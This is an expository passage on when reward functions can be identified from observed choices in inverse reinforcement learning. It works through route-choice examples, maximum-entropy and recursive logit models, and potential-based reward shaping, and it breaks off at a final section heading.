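# Identifiability of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Choices

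## The problem of inferring what people want from what they choose

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone is pursuing from their choices. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program receives a numerical reward and learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. In the inverse problem, an observer starts with the behaviour and tries to infer the reward.

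Suppose a driver's phone logs her route to work every morning for a year. She can take the motorway, which has a £3 toll and takes 20 minutes, or the old road, which is free and takes 30. The log shows that she takes the motorway. She may do so because she values her time, but she might also hate traffic lights, have an employer who pays the toll, or never have tried the old road. Companies already infer preferences from choices like hers on a huge scale. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, to their knowledge the largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning.

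### A trip as a series of decisions

Most work on the problem describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of choice over many steps. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, and transition probabilities T(s′|s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step the person has to wait for it.

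A policy π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a when in state s. The value of a policy from a state s is the total discounted reward that someone following it can expect:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance and the policy leave open. It also helps to have a number for a single action. Taking a now and following π afterwards is worth

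Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) V^π(s′)

with the sum running over the possible next states s′. An optimal policy is one whose value is the highest attainable from every state.

On a road network, each junction is a state and the roads leading out of it are the actions. Taking a road brings the driver to the junction at its far end, so the transition probabilities are all 1 or 0 unless the modeller wants to allow for surprises such as closures. The reward for a road is minus whatever mix of time, money and irritation matters to the driver. The destination needs separate treatment because the trip ends there. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a terminal state as one in which every action leads back to the same state and earns zero reward. Terminal states are also called absorbing states.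 The driver's office can be modelled this way, since she stays there once she arrives and her total reward stops changing.

The value of the driver's policy at her front door is then minus the expected cost of the trip, and an optimal policy with γ = 1 follows the lowest-cost route. Theorists usually keep γ below 1 so that infinite sums stay finite, but a trip that ends doesn't need this if every link has a positive cost. When she drives to the dentist instead, the link rewards stay the same but the absorbing state changes, so the trip is a different decision process on the same roads.

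### Too little data, and data that could never be enough

If the phone kept logging forever and she kept coming back to junction s, the share of visits on which she takes road a would converge to π(a|s), so counting would reveal the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point this out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* and use it to split the task in two. More data solves the statistical problem of estimating the policy from a finite log, but the separate problem of inferring the reward from the policy remains even when the policy is known perfectly.

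Identifiability belongs to the second problem. An assumed rule of choice defines a map f from a reward function to the data that a person with that reward would generate. A reward function is identifiable when f never sends two different reward functions to the same data, so an observer can recover the reward function from the data. Often it can be recovered only up to a stated set of changes, such as adding a constant. The feasible set contains every reward function that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed rule, and identifiability concerns how large this set is when the data are unlimited.

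Suppose the driver in the commute example cares only about minutes and money, values a minute at x pence, and always picks the cheaper route. The motorway costs her 300 + 20x pence and the old road 30x pence, so she takes the motorway only if x is at least 30. If she takes it every morning, the feasible set for x is everything from 30 upwards, whether she commutes for a month or fifty years under the same toll.

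This example makes the observer's task easier than it usually is. Rawat and Rust write the map with three inputs: the reward, the discount factor and the person's beliefs about what follows from each action. In general, all three are hidden. A driver who wrongly thinks the old road is always jammed will avoid it almost regardless of how much they value their time. Researchers commonly assume that beliefs match the real probabilities, which economists call rational expectations, and take the discount factor as known. Even under both assumptions, choices usually don't determine the reward.

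### How much identification a purpose needs

Skalse and colleagues give a test for whether a large feasible set is a problem. Let g(r) be whatever the observer wants to compute from the reward, such as a route to recommend. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that generate the same data also give the same answer, that is, if f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂). The result depends on g, and people have wanted inferred rewards for at least four rather different purposes.

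Imitation is the least demanding. A self-driving car that should commute the way she does needs her policy, and the reward is useful only for handling situations she never met. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down. It models the expert's reward as a weighted sum of known features and learns the task from demonstrations. Rawat and Rust note that a program that matches the expert's expected feature totals imitates her successfully, even though the weights remain undetermined. On the commute, any x above 30 sends the car down the motorway, so the exact value doesn't matter to the owner.

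Predicting her behaviour in the same setting also requires only her policy, but it requires the whole policy, including her less common choices. If she uses the old road one morning in ten, a traffic planner adding up thousands of drivers has to count those trips, though an imitator can ignore them.

Two drivers with identical logs can choose differently when the setting changes. If the toll rises to £5, the break-even value of time rises to 50 pence a minute, so a driver with x = 40 moves to the old road and one with x = 60 stays on the toll road. Economists know a version of this problem as the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when government policy shifts, so a pattern fitted under the old policy can fail under the new one. Cao and colleagues give this as their reason for wanting the specific reward that people face, not just any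 reward that fits.

Rawat and Rust give a larger example from Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little over time that nobody could estimate the effect of a cut from historical data. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what would happen under others. In their model, a lower car tax combined with a higher petrol tax leaves most Danes better off, raises total revenue from cars and reduces carbon emissions. These results are simulated and depend on the assumptions used to identify the preferences.

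Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same case for rewards in machine learning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) reports his argument that a reward function transfers better than a policy, because a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless while the reward still applies. That is right about the person's true reward, but it doesn't show that an arbitrary member of the feasible set will predict correctly after a change. Both x = 40 and x = 60 can be applied to the new toll equally easily, and they lead to opposite forecasts.

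The most demanding purpose is judging what is good for the person. If a bypass would save her five minutes a day, the log shows that it is worth at least £1.50 to her but gives no upper limit. Comparing her gain with her neighbour's also requires a common unit. All of this assumes that the preferences she acts on reflect what is good for her, which route data cannot test.

### Where the question comes from

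Control engineers studied this problem well before machine learning researchers did. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) took an optimal policy and the constraints of the problem as given and asked which criteria lead to that policy. They found methods for solving some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman considered linear-quadratic control, in which a system responds linearly to its controls and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and the controls. He asked whether someone who observes the optimal controls could recover the coefficients of the cost.

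In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on purchases alone, an approach later called revealed preference. In 1973 Daniel McFadden published a statistical model of single choices in which the observer cannot see part of each option's appeal, and in 1987 John Rust extended it to sequences of choices that have future consequences. Work in this line is called structural estimation because it aims to recover the preferences and beliefs behind behaviour, not just summarise the behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, structural estimation and inverse reinforcement learning developed independently and ended up with closely related mathematics.

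The machine-learning version of this problem dates from Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to Arora and Doshi, he intended it partly for modelling human and animal behaviour, for which a reward function is hard to specify by hand. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Russell, characterised the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. They called the central difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that the set is large and includes reward functions that nobody would accept as an explanation. They proposed choosing a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This heuristic selects one reward from the set but does not guarantee that it is the person's own.

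### A chooser who never makes a mistake

Ng and Russell's characterisation applies to someone who always acts optimally. It comes down to checking single departures. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, no other action followed by a return to the policy would do better. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition in matrix form:

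(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a

Here r is the list of rewards, P_a is the table of transition probabilities when the person takes action a in every state, P_π is the same table under the observed policy, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r is the list of state values under the policy, so each line of the condition compares the expected value of the next state under the policy's action with its expected value under a. The inequalities are linear in r, so any average of two feasible reward functions is also feasible.

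Setting r to zero everywhere satisfies every constraint, because both sides equal zero. Someone with this reward has no reason to prefer one action over another, so any behaviour is optimal for them, including the behaviour in the log. The same is true of any constant reward. Adding a constant c to a reward in every state changes the value of every policy by c/(1 − γ), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

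On a trip, adding the same amount to the reward in every state leaves choices unchanged only if the destination is included. Suppose the motorway route has two links, the old road has six, and the driver values a minute at 40 pence, so that the motorway costs her £11 and the old road £12. If every link becomes 30 pence cheaper and the destination stays at zero, the motorway falls to £10.40 and the old road to £10.20, and she switches. Fixing the destination's reward at zero therefore rules out this kind of shift, because a bonus per link favours routes with more links. It does not rule out the all-zero reward, under which a route that never reaches the destination is as good as one that does.

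Multiplying a reward by a positive number also changes nothing for an optimal chooser, because it scales every value by the same factor. Amin and Singh regard both changes as a matter of units. They propose to shift and scale every non-constant reward so that its smallest entry is 0 and its largest is 1, and to treat rewards that then match as the same. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). This seems fine for prediction, but it loses information that matters for welfare, because a driver who is desperate to save ten minutes and one who mildly prefers to do so end up with the same numbers.

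Other rewards in the feasible set differ from the driver's true reward by more than a change of units. A construction adapted from Cao and colleagues assigns a reward of 0 to the road she would take at each junction and −1 to every other road. Her policy is the only optimal policy under this reward. But a driver who had this reward would pay any toll and sit through any delay, because the reward depends on neither. It therefore reproduces her log perfectly but is useless for predicting the effect of a new toll.

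The assumption of perfect choice also fits real logs badly. An optimal chooser typically has a single best action in each state and always takes it, but real people do different things in the same observable situation. Rawat and Rust call this mismatch statistical degeneracy. Suppose the driver takes the old road once in the year, with the toll and travel times unchanged. If she never errs and cares only about minutes and money, the two routes must be exactly tied, so her value of time must be exactly 30 pence a minute. A single trip would then determine a value that fifty years of regular commuting could not. Because such an estimate isn't believable, researchers usually assume that the probability of choosing a route rises smoothly with its reward, so that the second-best route is sometimes chosen too.

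## The maximum-entropy model of choice

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed a model to predict where taxi drivers would go. In the model, a traveller may take any route, and the probability of each route rises exponentially with its total reward.

In a small example network, two junctions, A and B, lie between an origin O and a destination D. Five one-way links connect these four points, with costs of 1 for O-A, 3 for A-D, 2 for O-B, 1 for B-D and 1 for A-B. A driver has three routes from O to D. O-A-D costs 4, while O-B-D and O-A-B-D both cost 3.

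### From average features to route probabilities

The derivation starts from a forecasting problem. The observer describes each link by a list of features, such as its length, its speed limit and whether it begins with a left turn. Adding these up along a route ζ gives the route's feature counts, f(ζ). The observer then looks for a probability P(ζ) for every route such that the average counts under P equal the average counts f̃ in the log:

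Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = f̃

Abbeel and Ng had already used this matching condition for imitation, but many distributions usually satisfy it. Suppose the only feature is cost and the driver's trips cost 3.155 on average. She might take O-A-D on 15.5% of trips and divide the rest between the two cheaper routes, O-B-D and O-A-B-D. The average cost is the same however she divides them, even if she never uses O-A-B-D.

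Ziebart and colleagues choose among these distributions by the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ), measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one route is certain and highest when all routes are equally likely. The principle selects the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the averages, so the forecast favours a route only as far as matching the averages requires. In the example, never using O-A-B-D gives an entropy of 0.43, and splitting the cheaper trips equally between the two routes gives the maximum, 1.02.

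To find the maximum in general, give each feature a multiplier, collect these in a list w, and add one more multiplier η for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

−ln P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + η = 0

so P(ζ) is proportional to exp(w·f(ζ)). The next step is to interpret the multipliers as preferences. If θ lists the reward per unit of each feature, a route's total reward is r(ζ) = θ·f(ζ), and putting w = θ/λ gives

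P(ζ) = exp(r(ζ)/λ) / Z, with Z = Σ exp(r(ζ′)/λ)

where the sum in Z runs over all routes ζ′ to the destination. The 2008 paper fixes λ at 1. This costs nothing in fit, because doubling λ and every reward together leaves all the probabilities as they were. Choices can therefore reveal rewards only in units of the noise.

With λ = 1, the three routes have weights e⁻⁴, e⁻³ and e⁻³, which sum to 0.118. Dividing each weight by the sum gives a probability of about 0.155 for O-A-D and 0.422 for each of the others. At λ = 0.5 the probability of O-A-D falls to 0.063, and as λ grows all three probabilities approach one third.

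The noise in the driver's choices helps the observer infer her reward. The all-zero reward fits any log from a driver who never errs, but under this model it predicts a share of one third for each route, so shares of 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422 rule it out. How often she takes an inferior route also indicates how much worse it is.

### Fitting the weights

Given a log, the observer looks for the weights that make the logged routes most probable. With λ = 1, the gradient of the average log-likelihood is

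∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

which is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones. Suppose the observer first guesses a weight of −0.5 per unit of cost. The model then gives O-A-D a share of 0.233 and predicts an average cost of 3.233, against 3.155 in the log. The gradient is about −0.08, so the weight should be more negative. At −1 the two averages agree and the gradient is zero. When transitions are certain the log-likelihood has no false peaks, so simple hill-climbing works.

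The weight does not converge if the driver never takes O-A-D. Her average cost is then exactly 3, which no finite weight can match, because the model always gives O-A-D some probability. The weight therefore decreases towards minus infinity, the limit in which she never errs.

Matching the driver's average feature counts is enough to imitate her but not to find her weights. Total reward is linear in the features, so two ways of behaving with the same average counts earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are.

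Several sets of weights may produce the same distribution. If every road takes two minutes per kilometre, a driver who cares only about distance can behave exactly like one who cares only about time. The ambiguity grows if the observer gives each link its own cost instead of using features. Five link costs then determine only two independent route shares. For instance, adding 1 to the cost of O-A and subtracting 1 from the costs of both A-D and A-B leaves every route's total unchanged.

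Missing features can distort the estimated reward weights. Suppose a driver avoids a road because it passes a school at closing time, and the observer has no data on schools. The fitted model will still match the average of every recorded feature, but the weights on speed or distance may partly reflect her dislike of passing the school.

### Choosing one link at a time

Real networks have far too many routes to list, so the model needs a form that works junction by junction. The Bellman equation of ordinary planning sets the value of a state equal to the value of its best action. The soft Bellman equation replaces that maximum with the logarithm of a sum:

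v(s) = λ ln Σₐ exp( [r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)] / λ )

The inner sum runs over next states s′, and v is the soft value function. The probability of an action is then

π(a|s) = exp( [r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) − v(s)] / λ )

A person who follows this rule behaves as if she maximised her expected reward plus λ times the entropy of her choice at each step. As λ shrinks to zero, the soft value approaches the ordinary one.

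For the network with γ = 1 and λ = 1, we calculate the soft values backwards from the destination. The soft value is 0 at D, −1 at B, ln(e⁻³ + e⁻²) = −1.687 at A, and −2.138 at O. The driver therefore takes O-A with probability 0.578 and, once at A, continues to B with probability 0.731. Multiplying these probabilities gives O-A-B-D a share of 0.422, which matches the route formula.

The two calculations agree because the soft values of the intermediate junctions cancel when the link probabilities along a route are multiplied. This leaves exp((r(ζ) − v(O))/λ), so v(O) = λ ln Z. The cancellation requires γ = 1 and deterministic transitions. With discounting, the link-by-link rule defines the model, and the route formula no longer holds.

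Earlier Bayesian work used a slightly different rule, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value, assuming the person acts perfectly afterwards. On the network, both links out of O lead to a best total cost of 3, so each gets a probability of one half. O-B-D then has a share of 0.5 and O-A-B-D only 0.366, though they cost the same. Ziebart and colleagues regard this as a fault, known as label bias, in which routes with equal rewards get unequal probabilities because of where the roads branch. The choice of rule also affects the inferred reward. An observer who applied the Bayesian rule to the shares of 0.155, 0.422 and 0.422 would conclude that O-A-B-D costs 0.31 less than O-B-D.

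A network with loops has infinitely many routes, so Z is finite only if their weights shrink fast enough. Positive costs don't ensure this. If two circuits start and end at the same junction and each costs 0.5, every extra round multiplies the total weight by 2e^(−0.5), or about 1.21, and the sum diverges. Even when Z is finite, the model gives looping trips some probability. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2020) includes a four-node example with a link back to the start, in which looping trips have a share of about 3%.

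### When the outcome of a choice is uncertain

Suppose the driver chooses between a road with a reward of −3 and a tunnel with a reward of −1 when clear and −6 when jammed. The tunnel is jammed half the time, and she finds out only once she is inside. Its average reward is −3.5, so she should usually take the road.

The 2008 paper handled random transitions with an approximation, on the stated assumption that the randomness has little effect on behaviour. The approximation weights each possible trip by exp(r(ζ)) times the probability of the chance events along the way. The tunnel then has a weight of ½e⁻¹ + ½e⁻⁶ = 0.185 and the road a weight of e⁻³ = 0.050, so the predicted share of trips through the tunnel is 79%. Because the formula takes exponentials before it averages, almost all of the tunnel's weight comes from the case where it is clear, as if the driver could choose to have no traffic.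 Read as a distribution over whole trips, the formula implies that the tunnel is clear on 99% of the trips through it. Rawat and Rust describe this as a bias towards risk and trace it to an entropy that counts the randomness of the world together with that of the driver.

In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) separate the two with a quantity called causal entropy:

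H = E[ −Σ ln π(aₜ | s₁, …, sₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) ]

Causal entropy conditions each action only on what has happened by the time she acts. Ordinary conditional entropy would condition on the whole sequence of states, including the jam she hasn't met yet. Maximising causal entropy under the same matching condition leads to the soft Bellman equation above, which averages over next states inside the exponential. The tunnel's weight becomes e^(−3.5) = 0.030 and its share falls to 38%. The two versions are the same when transitions are deterministic.

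An observer using the plain version would have to add about 1.8 to the tunnel's cost to fit a driver who takes the tunnel 38% of the time. Someone might well interpret this extra cost as a fear of tunnels.

Ziebart and colleagues also justify the causal version formally. Suppose a forecaster knows only the feature averages and the transition probabilities, and incurs a penalty of −ln p when an event with forecast probability p happens. The maximum-causal-entropy forecast has the smallest possible worst-case penalty. That is a good reason to use it for prediction, but it doesn't show that people choose this way, and inferring a reward depends on how they choose.

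### The same formulas from unobserved tastes

John Rust's 1987 model of sequential choice assumes that the chooser, here a driver, optimises perfectly. At each junction, though, she has a private reason ε(a) for or against each road out, such as a bakery she feels like passing that day. She takes the road with the highest total of reward r(s, a), ε(a) and expected future value. The observer knows which junction she is at but not her private reasons, which economists call taste shocks. The version that matches maximum entropy assumes that the shocks are independent across roads and over time and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with mean zero and scale λ.

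The Gumbel distribution makes the calculation easy. Let q(a) be the value of a road before its shock. The probability that q(a) + ε(a) lies below some number x is

exp( −c exp(−(x − q(a))/λ) )

where c is a constant that sets the mean shock to zero. To get the probability that every road lies below x, multiply these together, which adds up the terms inside the outer exponential. The result is another Gumbel distribution, with mean λ ln Σ exp(q(a)/λ). So the expected value of the best road is exactly the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation. A similar calculation shows that road a is the best one with probability exp(q(a)/λ) / Σ exp(q(a′)/λ), which is the link-by-link rule.

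*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives the full proof that the two models have the same equations. The same reward and discount factor produce the same policy in both, so one cannot tell from choice data which model generated it.

The average shock on a road that she chooses is −λ ln π(a|s). This is large for roads she rarely takes, because only a large shock would get her to take them. Averaged over all her choices, it equals λ times the entropy, so the entropy term is her average gain from the shocks. On the five-link network, her average reward excluding shocks is −3.155 and the shocks add 1.017, which gives a soft value of −2.138.

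Transport researchers call the road-network version recursive logit. Fosgerau and colleagues proposed it in 2013, with no discounting and the destination as an absorbing state. Zimmermann and Frejinger point out that it is equivalent to the 2008 maximum-entropy model, though the two groups worked independently. It also comes with a faster way of solving for the soft values. Writing z(s) = exp(v(s)/λ) turns the soft Bellman equation into

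z(s) = Σₐ exp(r(s, a)/λ) z(s′)

which is linear in z, so a computer can solve it exactly even on a network with loops.

Route-choice researchers more commonly list some plausible routes for each trip and fit a choice model to the list. The options that the observer assumes the person considered are part of the model too, and getting them wrong can reverse the sign of an estimated preference. Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated travellers on a network with fifteen routes and a true weight of −2 on travel time. With a list of five routes, plus whichever route the traveller had taken, the fitting procedure didn't converge and gave an estimate of +3.35, which would mean that travellers preferred longer trips. A list of twelve routes gave −2.06, and recursive logit, which needs no list, gave −2.15.

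Including too many routes in the model did less harm in their tests. When the simulated travellers ignored the three worst routes, recursive logit still gave −2.04. This was a mild test, though, because those routes were so slow that hardly anyone would have taken them.

### Noise in the driver, or ignorance in the observer

In Rust's account, the driver has a reason for every choice, and her choices look random only to the observer. In the machine-learning account, she directly prefers to mix her choices. Rawat and Rust find this hard to motivate because it is not clear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. They mention one possible answer, from Matějka and McKay in 2015, in which people give up some utility to learn about their options and entropy measures how much. That result covers a single choice, and a sequence of choices would need a model that also tracks what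 the person has learned so far. One could also treat her trips on O-A-D as simple mistakes.

The log is identical under both interpretations, but the choice between them matters when someone acts on the result. Suppose the council closes A-D, a link that only the highest-cost route uses. If she had good private reasons for taking that route on the days she did, the closure makes her worse off, and her soft value at O falls from −2.138 to −2.307. If those trips were mistakes, the closure makes her better off, because her average cost falls from 3.155 to 3.

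The interpretation matters less for prediction, since all the accounts give the same forecast as long as λ stays the same. But λ may change. For example, a better navigation app could correct her mistakes without changing her taste for bakeries.

The assumptions about the shocks are also somewhat doubtful. Rawat and Rust call them restrictive and attribute their popularity largely to the computation they save. Normally distributed shocks, for example, give no closed-form formula for the choice probabilities. The assumption that shocks are independent over time implies that detouring past her mother's house today doesn't make a driver more likely to do it tomorrow.

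### Routes that share roads

In the maximum-entropy model, the ratio of two routes' probabilities depends only on the difference in their rewards, whatever other routes exist. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it causes particular trouble on road networks.

Suppose the council builds a traffic island in the middle of B-D, so that drivers can pass it on either side at a cost of 1. Nothing important has changed for the driver, but the model now has five routes, four of which cost 3, and the predicted share of O-A-D drops from 15.5% to 8.4%. The model gives her a separate taste shock for each side of the island, even though the two sides share almost everything she could like or dislike about the road. The better of two shocks is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more on average than a single one. If her real share of O-A-D stays at 15.5%, an observer who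 fits the model and holds the other costs fixed will conclude that A-D costs 2.31 instead of 3.

Ziebart and colleagues saw an advantage in giving equal probabilities to routes with equal rewards. This makes sense when the routes are separate, but much less when two of them are nearly the same road. The Bayesian rule that they criticised for label bias handles the island better, since it gives O-A-D a share of 13.4% with or without it.

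*A Nested Recursive Logit Model for Route Choice Analysis* (Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger, 2014) addresses this problem by giving each link k its own noise scale λₖ, which applies to the choice at the far end of that link. The soft Bellman equation stays the same except that λₖ replaces λ. At the traffic island, the observer can set the scale close to zero because the two sides hardly differ. With a scale of 0.1 there and 1 elsewhere, the second side adds only 0.07 to the soft value at B, and the share of O-A-D is 14.6%.

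The paper's example has six routes in two groups of three, where the routes in a group share a first link. Removing the most popular route makes the other two in its group 151% more likely and those in the other group 93% more likely. Under ordinary recursive logit, the probabilities of all five would rise by the same proportion. The uneven increase seems closer to how drivers would react, since people who lose a route will often want a similar one.

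The nested model's equations are no longer linear and take longer to solve. On a real network with more than 7,000 links, Mai and colleagues found that the nested model fitted the observed routes much better than recursive logit, but the two were closer in predictive accuracy. They also couldn't estimate a separate scale for every link, so they made the scales depend on a few parameters. The inferred reward depends on this restriction. From choices between two roads, an observer can infer only the difference in the roads' values divided by the scale λₖ, so a strong preference with a lot of noise produces the same behaviour as a weak one with little noise. With a single λ, this ambiguity leaves only the overall unit of reward unknown. If the scale could take any value at every junction, the observer also couldn't tell how one road's reward compares with another's.

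## Which rewards the same behaviour allows

Suppose a person follows the maximum-entropy model, and an observer has unlimited data on their choices and knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor γ and the noise scale λ. The observer then knows the policy exactly, but many reward functions lead to that policy. Cao and colleagues describe all of them with one formula, which gives exactly one reward function for each possible soft value function. The observer cannot tell from the policy which soft value function is the right one.

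### One reward for each soft value function

The maximum-entropy rule for π(a|s) contains both the reward r and the soft value function v. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

with the sum running over next states s′. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues covers any policy that gives every action a positive probability and any γ below 1. For each function v that assigns a number to every state, there is exactly one reward that produces the policy and has v as its soft value function, and it is the reward in this formula.

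There can't be more than one such reward, because π and v together fix everything on the right-hand side. The formula also always works. If we put its reward into the soft Bellman equation and use v for the future values, the future terms cancel, leaving λ ln Σₐ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ). The probabilities sum to 1, so this equals v(s), and v solves the equation.

The proof still has to rule out a second solution u, since the person's soft values might be u and not v. Let g(s) = (u(s) − v(s))/λ be the gap between them. Substituting the reward into the equation for u gives

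exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp( γ Σ T(s′|s, a) g(s′) )

The right-hand side is an average of terms that are each at most exp(γ max g), so at the state with the largest gap, max g ≤ γ max g. Because γ is below 1, the largest gap is at most zero. The same argument at the state with the smallest gap shows that the smallest gap is at least zero. So every gap is zero, and u = v.

For example, suppose a taxi driver waits for fares at either the airport or the city centre, and after each fare he chooses whether to stay with the same rank or switch to the other, indefinitely. Suppose also that γ = 0.9, λ = 1, and he stays with probability ½ at each rank. If v is zero at both ranks, the formula gives all four choices the same reward, ln ½ = −0.69, so he is indifferent between them. If v is 10 at the airport and 0 in the centre, the reward is 9.31 for leaving the airport, 0.31 for staying there, −9.69 for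 going to the airport from the centre, and −0.69 for staying in the centre. With these rewards, he would still stay with probability ½ at each rank.

We can find the size of the feasible set by counting unknowns. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy gives k − 1 independent numbers per state, or n(k − 1) in total. That leaves n free numbers, one for each v(s). The taxi driver has four rewards and his policy gives two numbers, so two remain free.

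Setting v to zero everywhere always gives a valid reward, r(s, a) = λ ln π(a|s). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this a myopic reward, because a person with it could ignore the future and still behave optimally. They also show that fitting a policy directly to the log by maximum likelihood is equivalent to one standard form of inverse reinforcement learning restricted to myopic rewards. An algorithm that may choose any reward can therefore return λ ln π, which would fit the log perfectly but give no information about the person's aims beyond what the policy already contains.

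### What a choice mixes together

The cause of the ambiguity is easier to see from the ratio of two action probabilities:

λ ln( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Here Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) is the value of an action including its consequences. The policy determines exactly how much better one action is than another in the same state. This is far more information than a perfect optimiser's choices give, since those only imply inequalities. But the choice depends only on the sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of wherever the action leads.

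In the second version of the taxi driver's rewards, leaving the airport brings an immediate reward of 9.31, but he gives up a position whose discounted value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The net gain is 0.31, the same as for staying. We can tell from his log only that the two options are equally good. We can't use it to compare the values of the two ranks, because he is always at one of them when he decides and so never chooses between being at the airport and being in the centre.

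Subtracting one feasible reward from another makes this more precise. The terms in ln π cancel, and the difference is

φ(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) φ(s′)

where φ is the difference between the two soft value functions. Imagine someone who receives only this difference as a reward. Over time they expect to collect φ(s₀) − γφ(s₁) + γφ(s₁) − γ²φ(s₂) and so on, and everything after the first term cancels. They end up with φ(s₀) whatever they do. So two reward functions explain the same behaviour when they differ by a reward whose expected total the person can't influence.

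Kang proves that such a change is harmless by adding φ(s) to the Q-value of every action in state s. This raises the state's soft value by φ(s) and leaves the action probabilities unchanged. He credits the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with the corresponding 2002 identification result for models with private taste shocks. Cao and colleagues stated it for the maximum-entropy model almost two decades later.

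### Potential shaping

The same expression had appeared earlier in work on a different problem. Designers of reinforcement-learning programs often add bonus rewards, such as a bonus for getting closer to a goal, so that the program learns faster. This is called reward shaping. But a program that earns a bonus for every step towards the goal and loses nothing for stepping back may earn more reward by moving back and forth than by reaching the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to bonuses of the wrong form.

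The safe form attaches a number φ, called a potential, to every state and pays the difference between the two ends of each step. With the sign that matches the theorem above, the new reward is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + φ(s) − γφ(s′)

The shaped reward depends on the state s′ that the person actually reaches as well as on the action. The added terms cancel along every sequence of states, whatever its probability, so potential shaping leaves both optimal and maximum-entropy policies unchanged under every transition law.

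The formula of Cao and colleagues uses rewards of the form r(s, a), which average the potential of the next state over the possible next states. Adding this averaged potential to the reward does not alter behaviour under the transition probabilities used for the averaging, but it may under others.

In the previous section's example, the tunnel had a reward of −1 when clear and −6 when jammed, with even odds, and the driver chose it over a road with a reward of −3 on 38% of trips. Setting φ = 5 for being in a jammed tunnel and φ = 0 everywhere else moves −5 of the jammed tunnel's reward to the moment she enters. Entering then has a reward of −5 if the tunnel turns out to be jammed and 0 if it is clear, and driving through has a reward of −1 in both cases. Averaging the entry reward gives a third version, with −2.5 for entering in either case and −1 for driving through. All three reward functions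 give the tunnel an average total reward of −3.5, so they all predict that she takes it on 38% of trips.

Then the council repairs the tunnel and jams fall to one trip in ten. Under the original reward, the tunnel's average reward rises to −1.5 and its share to 82%. The shaped reward that subtracts 5 only for jams gives the same forecast. The averaged reward still subtracts 2.5 on every trip, so it predicts 38%, the same share as before the repair. It describes a driver who dislikes the tunnel itself and doesn't mind jams. A log from before the repair isn't enough to distinguish her from a driver who hates jams, but comparing it with a log from after the repair could be.

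Skalse and colleagues call the change from "5 if jammed" to "2.5 always" S′-redistribution. The term covers any change to the rewards for an action's possible outcomes that keeps their average the same, and any change to the rewards for outcomes that cannot happen. If an observer lets rewards depend on the outcome, the feasible set in a single environment includes every combination of shaping and redistribution.

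*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) states that potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant are the only reward changes guaranteed to preserve optimal policies when nothing more is assumed about the environment. Cao and colleagues point out that potential shaping doesn't cover every reward that fits a given policy. The two results are compatible because the first concerns changes that are safe in every environment, while the second concerns changes that can't be detected in a single environment. Inferring a reward in one environment and using it in another requires something closer to the 1999 property, but a log from a single environment only guarantees the weaker, single-environment property.

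### Counting what link choices reveal

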